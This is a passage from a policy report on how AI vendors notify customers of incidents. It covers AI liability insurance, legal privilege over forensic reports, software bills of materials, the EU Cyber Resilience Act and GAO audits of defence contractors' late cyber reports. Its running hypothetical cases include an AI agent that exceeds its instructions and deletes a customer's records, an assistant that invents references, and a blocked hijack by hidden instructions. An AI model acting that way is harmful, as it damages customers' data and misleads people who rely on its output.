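| Testudo, launched January 2026 | Lawsuits over generative AI, on claims-made terms | A lawsuit or a credible threat of one |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy, launched October 2024 | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU AI Act | A failure in a model the policyholder develops or deploys itself |

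These products limit whom they cover and how much they pay. AXA XL's policy excludes companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT, which is what most businesses do. Armilla covers up to $25 million per policyholder. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, offers up to $50 million.

Munich Re's trigger is the most promising for lesser incidents because it depends on a measurement. If the policy sets a minimum accuracy for citations, a tool that invents references could fall below that minimum before any client notices the errors. The policy would cover the weakened update only if the measurements included how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

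The notice terms of these products are harder to find than their coverage limits. US insurers generally have to file standard policy forms with state regulators, but specialist insurers outside that system usually don't have to, and much of the new AI cover comes from them.

AIUC makes its cover conditional on certification against AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of the requirements. A company must have a written plan for privacy and security breaches that names the people responsible and covers how to notify those affected and fix the problem, with help from lawyers or insurers if needed. It needs another plan for outputs that cause significant harm to customers. Outside experts must test the agent's use of tools at least every three months, including whether it takes unauthorized actions.

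This could improve reporting indirectly. A vendor that tests its agent every quarter is more likely to find a fault, and a named employee is more likely to act on it. But a vendor with a notification plan hasn't promised to notify a particular customer by a particular date, and the second plan applies only to significant harm, so it would not cover the blocked hijack (D).

AIUC also has roles that could conflict. As Zeltser points out, it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. That incentive is real, but it is weakest for incidents too small to produce a claim.

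### What a buyer gains from an insured vendor

Business contracts often require a vendor to carry insurance and show a certificate to prove it. The main benefit to the buyer is that the vendor is more likely to be able to pay if it loses a lawsuit. The certificate also shows that an insurer was willing to accept the risk, but it is unclear how much this should reassure a buyer. Baharad (2024) asks what companies can infer from the insurance of a firm they deal with. Insurance may mean that an insurer is supervising the firm, or that the firm has less reason to be careful because someone else will pay.

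The insurance requirement doesn't give the buyer a right to notice. The vendor reports to its own insurer, which normally owes the buyer no duty to pass the information on. A large policy doesn't raise the vendor's liability either, and liability insurance covers only what the vendor legally owes. If the contract limits damages to 12 months' fees and the buyer pays $200,000 a year, a $25 million policy generally pays the buyer no more than $200,000.

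Insurance can delay notice to the customer. Liability policies commonly forbid policyholders to admit fault or promise compensation without the insurer's consent, so a vendor may wait for its insurer's approval before sending the customer a frank account of an incident. Many cloud contracts state that a notice is not an admission of fault, which should help reduce this delay.

A buyer's contract could require the vendor to tell the buyer whenever it gives its insurer notice of circumstances that involve the buyer's data or service. If the vendor had just told its insurer to expect a claim, it would have trouble arguing that the event was too minor to mention to the buyer. The buyer should also ask to see any AI exclusion, since a certificate of insurance may show the policy's limit but not its exclusions.

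None of this works well if the vendor insures itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored using a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A notice to a captive stays within the corporate group unless the captive has bought cover from an outside insurer.

### The deleted records and the false references

Suppose the vendor in the deleted-records case (B) has a claims-made policy for technology errors with a $50,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the vendor pays itself. The customer loses a day's work by 12 employees, worth about $6,000. The event could lead to a claim, so the policy may require or permit notice, but the insurer would pay nothing on a claim that small. The vendor gains from notice only if it suspects a larger loss, for example because the restored records are missing a week of orders.

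The customer might also claim on its own cyber policy. These policies often pay for lost income only after an interruption of several hours, and staff restored the records the same day. Coverage could also depend on how the policy defines "user". CSIS describes advice that security chiefs check this definition, because a policy that limits users to employees and contractors may not cover the acts of an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

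The false references (C) are a better fit for notice of circumstances. The consultancy knows which client received the report and what is wrong with it, so it can describe the likely claim precisely. Professional liability policies often exclude fee refunds but cover losses that a client suffers by relying on bad advice. So the consultancy has a strong reason to notify its insurer the day it finds the errors if the client has used the report to plan a $10 million programme, but much less reason if the client only wants its $400,000 fee back.

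An AI exclusion would largely remove this incentive. The company that supplied the AI assistant has little reason to notify its own insurer in either situation, because standard terms make the consultancy responsible for checking the output. The client learns nothing from the insurance process unless the consultancy tells it.

### Insurers as private regulators

Some scholars expect insurers to regulate safety as well as collect notices. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can sometimes do this better than governments. Good regulation depends on information about what people do, what precautions work and what harm results. Insurers have technological advantages in collecting this information, and they can use it to set conditions and prices. A condensed version from the Cato Institute adds that insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, while government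 regulators are not paid for performance.

If the argument holds for AI, insurers could use reports from many vendors to spot a common fault and then require all their policyholders to fix it. Customers would benefit without being notified.

Cyber insurance offers the closest test. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, conclude that this mostly failed. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second check besides a password) but not that the company had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based their prices on revenue and industry instead of security. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them.

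Others give insurers more credit. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says that insurers' worries about cyber risk helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) collects examples of success and failure and argues that the outcome depends on features of the market, such as whether firms can pay for the harm they cause. An author who works for AIUC replied to Schwarcz and Wolff on the LawAI blog, but also asked whether outside checks on AI might turn into "box-ticking exercises".

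The two sides disagree mainly about whether insurers make their customers safer. For incident reporting, the more basic issue is whether insurers find out what went wrong. Insurers could spread multi-factor authentication by asking for it on a form, without learning much from any particular breach.

### What lawyers let insurers see

Schwarcz and colleagues investigated this through 69 interviews, each 30 to 60 minutes long, between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. The sample included lawyers from 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and investigators from 65% of the cybersecurity firms with similar ties. Early participants were uncomfortable with being recorded, so the researchers didn't record the interviews. At least two researchers attended each interview, and one took notes. They later sent participants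 a summary to check and coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

After a breach, a company often hires a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators to try to keep their findings out of court. US law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared because a lawsuit is expected (work-product protection). But courts don't always accept that an investigation served a legal purpose, and several lawyers became more cautious after a 2020 ruling involving Capital One.

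Many lawyers responded by avoiding written findings. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and that at most 25% did afterwards. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

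Insurers almost never received written material from the investigators, even though they often paid for the investigation. Most lawyers answered insurers' factual questions by phone instead. One insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides but would not let insurers photograph them. The lawyers mainly feared losing legal protection, but some also worried that an insurer would use the documents to refuse the claim or raise premiums. The fear that discourages a company from sending a notice can therefore also limit what the insurer learns after receiving one.

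Many insurers accepted this. They usually pay for lawsuits that follow a breach, so a damaging report could cost them money, and some feared losing customers if they demanded more. But one foreign insurer refused to pay until it saw the report, and another lawyer said insurers asked for reports on claims in the millions of dollars but not on smaller ones. If that pattern holds for AI, insurers will know least about smaller incidents.

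The researchers acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common each practice is, and the interviews took place before companies widely used AI agents. But the legal pressure remains, as some courts are still sceptical of claims that forensic reports are protected, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes an October 2023 New Jersey decision in which a company that disclosed a short forensic report lost protection for the full one.

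Customers face the same obstacle. When a contract required a company to tell its business partners about a breach, lawyers commonly offered brief, confidential updates by phone. A vendor could meet a 48-hour notice deadline with such a call and reveal almost nothing about the cause. A clause that requires facts, such as which records an agent changed and when, is easier to enforce than one that requires the lawyers' investigation report, because privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts.

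Near misses may be better documented than incidents that affect someone. One lawyer ordered full reports only when an incident had affected nobody, because there was then little risk of anyone demanding to see them. The company could therefore write a thorough report on the blocked hijack and never share it outside the company.

Payment-card contracts show that a private agreement can overcome some of this secrecy. Card-industry rules require a certified investigator to examine a breach of card data and share the findings with the industry's council. After attackers breached the retailer Target in 2013, the card industry received its report, even though the company ran a second investigation under its lawyers' supervision and kept that one confidential.

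Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new legal privilege for incident investigations, combined with a duty to disclose specific forensic evidence. Companies could then write down what went wrong without giving opponents an account to use against them in a lawsuit, and outsiders would still get the evidence.

### Pooled and published claims data

Cyber insurers never pooled their incident data systematically, according to CSIS, so each insurer sees only its own claims. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting detailed accounts of incidents, because a plaintiff could obtain and use them against a policyholder. Officials had hoped insurers would gather such data, but a decade later, in 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

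AI insurers are starting with even less data. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, the organisers warned that most answers reflected opinions rather than data, because insurers often don't know how their customers use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a voluntary, anonymised incident database run by a US government agency. In its *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposes common categories for incidents and near misses, including "avoided harm" as a possible consequence. It also wants safeguards for legal privilege, without which lawyers would probably block many submissions.

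Some insurers do publish totals. Resilience, a cyber insurer, has released figures on its claims from January 2024 to June 2026, covering mid-size and large companies with average annual revenue of $2.04 billion. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) reports that Resilience treated attacks by autonomous AI as a warning sign because they had not yet appeared in its claims. The public can learn from such figures which kinds of loss are growing, but not which vendor's agent deleted a customer's records. The figures also exclude incidents that never become claims, such as the blocked hijack and most losses below a deductible.

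## What software component mandates have disclosed

In 2021, the US government began trying to use its purchasing power to make suppliers disclose the components of their software in a machine-readable list called a software bill of materials (SBOM). Studies so far suggest that few suppliers publish SBOMs, that the lists often have gaps, and that many buyers don't use those they receive. In January 2026, the White House budget office left each agency to decide whether to ask for SBOMs.

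A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components but doesn't report events, so it can't replace an incident notice. The SBOM policy is still useful evidence about incident clauses because the government relied largely on contracts to get information that suppliers weren't volunteering.

### How a component list leads to a warning

Most software includes code that other people wrote. An accounting program might use one free component to read spreadsheets and another to keep a log of errors, and each of these may depend on further components. This is a shortened entry from the SBOM of an invented accounting program:

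```
"name": "log4j-core",
"version": "2.14.1",
"supplier": { "name": "Apache Software Foundation" },
"licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
"purl": "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1"
```

The entry describes Log4j, a free logging component for programs written in Java. The last line is a standard identifier that lets a computer look up the component in databases of known flaws. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven fields that a US Commerce Department agency made the minimum in 2021: supplier, component name, version, unique identifier, relationships between components, author of the list and time of creation. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds others, including the licence and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file). Under the CISA document, the list's author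 should also state whether a missing item is unknown or being withheld.

Such a list is meant to help organisations find out whether they use a flawed component. In December 2021, news broke of a flaw in Log4j, a logging library, that let attackers take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text, sometimes just by typing it into a login box. Many organisations didn't know whether they were exposed, because Log4j was nested several layers deep in products they had bought.

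Suppose a buyer runs 400 programs and has SBOMs for 250 of them. It searches those SBOMs for versions of log4j-core older than 2.15.0, the first corrected release, and finds 30 programs that contain one. A program that contains the component isn't necessarily open to attack, since it may never use the faulty part, so the buyer needs each supplier to state whether its program is affected. Suppliers can do this in a standard format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). If they clear 18 of the 30, the buyer can concentrate on the other 12 and on the 150 programs without SBOMs. Version 2.15.0 needed further fixes within days, and the buyer could have run the search again.

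The SBOM entry would have been the same before and after the flaw became public, even if an attacker had already used the flaw to steal the buyer's data. The buyer gets a warning only because somebody else finds and announces the flaw.

### From an executive order to agencies' own choice

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028, on improving the nation's cybersecurity, in May 2021. Accounts differ on whether it required SBOMs. Bhuiyan and colleagues write that it mandated them in federal software purchasing. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes the order similarly, but also reports that participants from US agencies agreed at a July 2025 meeting that the SBOM language was voluntary. The order set a policy and left the details to later guidance. The Office of Management and Budget issued that guidance in 2022 in memo M-22-18, which let agencies ask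 for SBOMs but required a different document.

That document was an attestation, a signed statement that the producer followed the government's secure development practices. Agencies had to obtain one on a common form before using certain third-party software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). An attestation describes how a company works, not its product. Participants at the July 2025 meeting compared this to a clean kitchen, which can still produce dangerous food.

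An executive order of January 2025 would have required machine-readable evidence to support the attestations, but a later order that year withdrew the requirement. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Trump administration also dropped a plan to write the attestation process into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing.

The larger change came on 23 January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memo. In it, the budget office's director, Russell Vought, complained of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies may still use the attestation form and contractually require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. They must keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware and develop assurance policies that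 fit their risks.

A supplier's duties therefore depend on which part of the government is buying. For example, contractors interested in the Golden Dome missile-defence programme will need component-level lists from throughout their supply chains, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025). A company selling to an agency without such a contract term may not owe a list.

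### The European Union's separate duty to report events

The EU chose to legislate through its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software products sold in the EU and treats software components and security events separately. Manufacturers will have to include an SBOM in their technical documentation when the full product rules apply in December 2027. That documentation is mainly for regulators, and the Act doesn't oblige manufacturers to publish the SBOM or give it to customers.

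The duty to report events began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe incidents that affect a product's security and "actively exploited vulnerabilities", which are flaws that attackers have used. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that becomes aware of either has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, and within a month for a severe incident.

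Reports go through a single platform, described in the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Organisations that support open-source software must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. Unlike developers under the AI incident laws, manufacturers must inform affected users as well as the authorities.

The Act also leaves less room for delay than many contracts do. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer complaint or media report can start the reporting period, just as a manufacturer's own discovery can, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. However, each manufacturer still has to decide what counts as "becoming aware".

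| Duty | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM for a US agency | Supplier, if its contract requires one | Each agency decides |
| Secure-development attestation for a US agency | Supplier, if the agency asks for one | Each agency decides |
| Inventory of software and hardware | US agencies | Mandatory |
| SBOM in EU technical documentation | Manufacturers | Begins December 2027 |
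| EU reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Manufacturers and, in part, open-source organisations | Mandatory since 11 September 2026 |

The reporting threshold is still fairly high. TechTarget notes that the duty excludes routine bugs and flaws that a manufacturer patches before anyone exploits them. If the accounting program's maker had replaced Log4j before any attack on its product, it would not have had to report anything.

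A few AI incidents that fall below the AI laws' thresholds might be reportable under the Act. If a customer had installed the AI agent that deleted its records (B), the manufacturer might have to report a severe incident, because the Act covers events that damage a product's ability to keep important data available. The weakened update (A) and the false references (C) are unlikely to qualify, since neither is a security failure in the usual sense. The Act generally doesn't cover services that customers use only through a website.

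It is too early to judge how well manufacturers comply. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), an article by the security vendor Greenbone, quotes a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. If that is roughly right, many early reports will be late or missing because companies don't know they have to file them.

### How many suppliers publish lists

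The best count of published SBOMs comes from Maven Central, the main public repository of Java components. In *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central*, Gamage, Gonzalez Fernandez and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,445,910 releases, a tenth of the total, and found an SBOM alongside 7,290 of them, or 0.5%.

That average includes many releases from years when SBOMs were even rarer. Only 17 of the sampled releases from 2021 had an SBOM, which means few buyers could have traced Log4j in the way described above. The number rose to 1,384 in 2022, 2,575 in 2023 and 3,306 in the first eight months of 2024, which was still fewer than 2% of that year's sampled releases.

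Gamage and colleagues credit Executive Order 14028 with much of the increase. The timing fits, but the Log4j scare came seven months after the order and gave developers another reason to publish component lists. The count doesn't show how much of the increase came from each. It also covers only public components, so it would miss any list that a supplier gives a customer but never publishes.

In a Linux Foundation survey, 90% of 341 organisations said they were implementing or planning SBOMs. But *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) cites a study of the code-sharing site GitHub in which only 46% of the projects that used SBOM tools published the results.

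### How complete and accurate the lists are

Bhuiyan and colleagues took the component lists that GitHub automatically generates for 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages, and compared them with the seven-field US minimum. None of the lists met it, because GitHub never included a component's supplier.

Missing version numbers are a more practical problem, since a buyer needs the version number to tell a faulty release from a corrected one. In Swift, 98.8% of the lists gave a version for every component that the project used directly. The figure was 41.4% for Java and 29.9% for Python, the main language of AI development. When a component had no version, GitHub's tool also left out the components it depended on. A list for a Java program could therefore omit Log4j if the component that used it had no version.

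Different tools also produce very different lists for the same software. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six tools on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python, then did so again a year later with newer versions of the tools, generating 55,444 SBOMs in total. In the first round, two tools agreed on average on only 8% to 13% of the packages in a project, depending on the language. Agreement was no better in the second round. Some of the disagreement arises because tools differ in what they try to list, such as whether they include indirect components, so low agreement doesn't by itself show that most entries are wrong.

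Wang and colleagues measured the tools' accuracy against a manual check of 100 Python projects, which found 660 packages. The best tool detected 58.5% of the packages in the projects it could process, but it could process only 36 of the 100 projects. The next best detected 43% across 98 projects. All the tools were less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences. Developers were partly at fault because they had declared no version for about three-quarters of the packages.

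CISA's guidance says a buyer should be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't on the supplier's list. On these figures, that conclusion would often be unsafe. If suppliers' lists captured 58.5% of components and a buyer searched the lists for 100 products that all contained a faulty component, the buyer would find it on about 58 lists and wrongly treat the other 42 products as safe.

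Both studies tested automatic tools on open-source projects, so they don't measure the lists that commercial suppliers deliver under contract. A supplier knows its own product and can correct a tool's output. But many suppliers use the same kinds of tools, and a contract that requires only "an SBOM" gives them little reason to make corrections.

### Whether buyers use the lists

A software component list helps a buyer only if the buyer uses it. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025), a study of software organisations, found that few produced SBOMs or attestations and that using those they received was "not yet happening". Some interviewees may have regarded the tasks as compliance checkboxes that nobody strictly enforced. An earlier study of 17 interviewees and 65 survey respondents from 15 countries also found little use of SBOMs and a need for better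 tools.

The July 2025 meeting included only 12 people from six government agencies. They said that some vendors claimed they couldn't supply an SBOM, sent a partial one, or stated that a product used open-source software without saying which. One participant had used their agency's size to overcome this resistance, which smaller agencies couldn't do. Others found the SBOMs they did receive frustrating because the data was poor and useful only when combined with other sources.

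One participant said SBOMs had removed the need to analyse a product's entire code for each new version, because staff could see which components had changed. Another expected suppliers to update old components sooner to avoid embarrassment.

Suppliers were least willing to provide VEX statements, which indicate whether a product is affected by a vulnerability. Hamer and colleagues report that adoption was still low and that companies produced the statements only when told to. Participants said sharing vulnerability information could expose a company to legal liability, and mentioned the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the software company SolarWinds. A VEX statement is the closest of all the documents in the process to an incident notice, since it can oblige a supplier to admit that its own product has a problem.

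### Component lists for AI

An ordinary SBOM can cover the conventional software around an AI model, but not what makes the model behave as it does. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have started to fill this gap, outlining a shared approach in June 2025 and publishing a detailed list of minimum elements in May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) divides the elements into seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

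For each model, the list should give the name, version, producer, date of the latest update and a hash of the model's files. It should also describe the model's known limitations, how the producer trained it and which earlier model it came from. For each dataset, the list should say where the data came from, how the producer collected and processed it, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material.

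The guidance doesn't name adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without replacing the model. A supplier could record one under the model's fine-tuning history, but a contract should ask for adapters by name. The working group also considered an entry for how much a system can decide or do on its own, but left it out.

The minimum elements guidance from CISA and its G7 partners is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with the EU AI Act, whose parallel duties will be binding once they take effect. CISA's own July 2026 update adds no elements for AI systems.

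Public information about models is a poor starting point for such lists. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to build AI component lists from the pages of 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each model had more than 100 downloads.

| Information | Share of the 97,940 lists that contained it |
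|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or other datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored only 69. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use in any of the lists, which is hard to believe across so many pages and suggests that it missed some of what developers had written. Suppliers under contract could also provide details that they don't publish. Still, the results show that a buyer can't count on generating a useful list from a model's public page.

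Even a complete list would help a buyer with only some of the five test cases.

| Case | What a complete AI component list could show | Would the buyer learn of the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A, the weakened update | A new model version, date and hash | Perhaps, if it then tests the model |
| B, the deleted records | Which databases the agent connects to | No |
| C, the false references | Which model the assistant uses, and its known weaknesses | Only if someone has reported the fault in that model |
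| D, the blocked hijack | The supplier's defences against hidden instructions | No |
| E, the stray test agent | Nothing, since the organisation isn't a customer | No |

The weakened update (A) is the most promising case. If the list gives version 4.1 on 1 June and version 4.2 on 15 June, the buyer knows something has changed and can rerun its safety tests. The list wouldn't show that the limits are looser unless the supplier had measured this and included the result among its security metrics. It also might not show a change that didn't alter the model itself, such as an edit to the hidden instructions the supplier gives it.

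Most businesses use AI models over the internet and never receive the model's files, so they can't compute the hash themselves and have to trust the supplier's entry. CISA wants a new SBOM for every software update but concedes that this could overwhelm suppliers and customers of cloud services, which change frequently. A contract could instead require a new SBOM only when the supplier changes the model, its adapters or its standing instructions.

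The false references (C) are closer to the Log4j case. If a researcher showed that version 4.2 of a model invents legal citations, a buyer with 60 AI products could search its component lists for that version and warn the staff who use it. But the search depends on somebody publishing the fault. The deleted records, the blocked hijack and the stray test agent are events, so a list of components would not reveal them.

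### What this implies for incident clauses

A government can abandon a purchasing rule almost as quickly as it adopted it. The budget office ended the attestation requirement with a two-page memo. By contrast, the EU had to pass new legislation to postpone parts of the AI Act. GSA's requirement to report weakened safeguards also rests on purchasing policy, so a later administration could withdraw it without going through Congress.

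Buyers also need to be able to use the information they request. The JavaScript projects that Bhuiyan and colleagues studied had an average of 1,143 components, too many for anyone to review without good software. An incident notice should be easier to act on, because one paragraph can cover what went wrong and what the customer should do. A buyer that names someone to read the notices, and tells suppliers who that is, would avoid much of what went wrong with SBOMs.

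A supplier's incident notices are harder to check than its component lists. One participant in the July 2025 meeting had asked a supplier for its source code and built an SBOM from it, which removed the need to trust the supplier's version. A buyer can't reconstruct a missing incident notice unless it has logs or can test the system itself. Suppliers' reluctance to issue VEX statements suggests they will resist incident notices more than they resisted component lists, so a clause that requires both should attach its strongest penalties to the notices.

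## Audits and statistics on whether contractors report on time

US defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering them. Government auditors sampled incidents from 2015 to 2021 and estimated that contractors had reported 51% of them more than four days after discovery. AI notification clauses are too new for an audit of this kind, so the best available evidence on whether suppliers comply with such clauses comes from older ones covering cyberattacks and faulty parts.

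### The 72-hour defence clause

The duty comes from clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's additions to the federal purchasing rules. The current version, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that result in a compromise, or in "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information. A contractor must report an incident if it affects any of the following:

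- an unclassified contractor system that handles sensitive defence information;
- the sensitive defence information on that system;
- the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract calls operationally critical, such as airlift.

The word "potentially" lets the clause cover some near misses, and the government doesn't have to show that it lost money. The contractor must also search for signs of compromise and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting.

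Contractors report incidents to the department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3). In *Report a Cyber Incident*, DC3 asks them for as much of the required information as they can obtain within 72 hours. Contractors need an approved digital certificate to file online. Those without one have to email or telephone DC3 for help, which can use up part of the 72 hours.

The clause also applies to subcontractors that handle the same information, including sellers of commercial products. A subcontractor reports directly to the department and gives the company that hired it only the report's number. An AI clause could similarly require the model's developer to notify the customer directly rather than through the software firm between them.

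### What the 2022 audit found

In its November 2022 report *DOD Cybersecurity*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the clause. DC3 had received 1,575 mandatory reports from 2015 to 2021. GAO grouped reports of the same event, leaving 1,443 incidents, and drew a random sample of 168, spread proportionally across the years. It then compared the date each contractor said it discovered the incident with the date of its first report.

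The records gave days but not hours, so GAO counted a report as late only if it arrived more than four days after discovery. By that measure, an estimated 51% of reports were late, and an estimated 20% arrived more than 20 days after discovery, each with a margin of error of up to eight percentage points. Across all 1,443 incidents, that implies about 740 late reports, including roughly 290 that arrived more than 20 days after discovery.

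The reports also left out much of what the department wanted to know.

| Information | Estimated share of incidents where it was missing, unclear or unknown |
|---|---|
| Whether the attack succeeded | 55% |
| Whether it affected sensitive defence information | 21% |
| Which defence programmes or systems it involved | 20% |
| Contract details or a government contact | 13% |

GAO based these figures on the contractor's latest report on each incident, so the gaps remained even after any updates. But only 11% of reports included a follow-up. DC3 officials said that expecting full information within three days was unrealistic, and that complete information generally mattered more to them than speed. Contractors in two discussion groups thought three days was reasonable for an initial report, although little is known by then. An AI clause would work better if it set a separate deadline for the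 full account instead of relying on the supplier to volunteer one.

The true share of late reports is probably higher than 51%. GAO could examine only incidents that contractors reported, and it had to accept the discovery dates they gave. DC3 officials said some companies treated an incident as "discovered" only after an internal review had validated it, which delayed the report by several weeks. If such a company gave the date its review ended as the discovery date, its report would have appeared to be on time.

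Companies also disagreed about what counted as an incident. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. According to DC3, several defence companies found the code on their systems but did not report it, because they hadn't seen it run or seen data leave. The clause's definition covers potential effects, so the department could fairly argue that they should have reported it. An AI developer that finds a weakened safeguard but no dangerous answers could easily reason the same way as those companies.

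Enforcement was also weak because DC3 could see that a report was late but could not penalise the company. The contracting officer had that power, and DC3 would have found it harder to identify the officer when a report lacked contract details or a government contact.

The department kept worse records of incidents on its own networks. Its internal rules required reports within 6 to 24 hours, but 91% of the reports gave no discovery date, so GAO couldn't tell how many were on time. Two of the internal teams, which together entered 69% of the incidents, said they recorded nothing until an incident was over. These figures don't measure contractors' reporting, but a customer that doesn't log dates will struggle to prove that its supplier was late.

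### Reports below the threshold

Between 2015 and 2021, contractors also sent 4,371 voluntary reports to DC3 about activity below the clause's threshold, nearly three times the number of mandatory reports. Companies will evidently report lesser events to a government office, at least when the office treats the reports confidentially and sends back useful warnings about threats, as the department's information-sharing programme does. GAO didn't measure how quickly the voluntary reports arrived or how many companies sent them, so a few large contractors may have sent most of them.

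Failed attacks also appeared in the mandatory reports, where contractors described the outcome of about 9% of incidents as a failed attempt. That is too few to suggest they reported every blocked attack, since large companies block attacks constantly. They seem to have used their own judgement about which attempts mattered.

### What has changed since

GAO recommended that the department find ways to encourage complete and timely reports from contractors, and has since closed the recommendation as implemented. In explaining the closure, GAO cited educational briefings that began in May 2023 and free security services for eligible companies, which should reduce the number of incidents. The briefings may have helped, but GAO gave no new figure for late reports, and the 51% estimate remains its latest on timeliness.

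The clause is still in force. The department paused outside certification of contractors' security in July 2026, but Redspin's *How Many DIB Cyber Incidents Go Unreported* (2026) points out that the pause did not affect the reporting duty. Redspin, which sells security services to defence contractors, also says there is no running public count of reports to DC3. It gives the example of IEH Corporation, a defence supplier whose phishing incident became public through a filing to investors.

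Under the clause, the department may share information from a contractor's report with organisations whose missions the incident may affect, those helping to diagnose it, and other defence companies in its information-sharing programme. It must protect details that identify the contractor. Some of the contractor's peers can therefore learn from the report, although it is not made public.

### A shared database of faulty parts

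Another US purchasing clause, Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) 52.246-26, comes closer to creating a common record of failures. It requires contractors to report certain counterfeit and defective items to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), an online database that participating agencies and companies can search. DoD, GSA, and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019) created the duty, effective 23 December 2019. Before then, a narrower rule covered counterfeit electronic parts in defence contracts.

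The current text, *Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2024), gives the contractor 60 days to report a problem after becoming aware of it or "having reason to suspect" it. A tip from a customer or another company can start the 60-day period. For counterfeits, the contractor must also notify the contracting officer. Contractors must check the database as part of their own quality control, which gives them a reason to want good reports from others.

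A defect that is not a counterfeit must meet two further conditions before a database report is necessary. The item must have more than one application, and the defect must be likely to cause danger, make the item fail, make it materially less usable or stop an agency from performing a vital mission. No report is necessary if the company where the defect arose has released the item to only one customer. This exemption is a sensible way to decide when notifying one customer is not enough. A similar rule for AI would put a fault in a model that hundreds of customers use into the shared record, but could let a fault in one agency's custom chatbot stay between the agency and its supplier.

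However, the existing clause would not cover most commercial AI. Contracting officers leave it out when they buy commercial products and services under the usual procedures, and contractors may not pass it down to commercial subcontractors. The clause also forbids reporting an item to the database while it is under criminal investigation, unless the law-enforcement agency approves.

### What auditors found in the database

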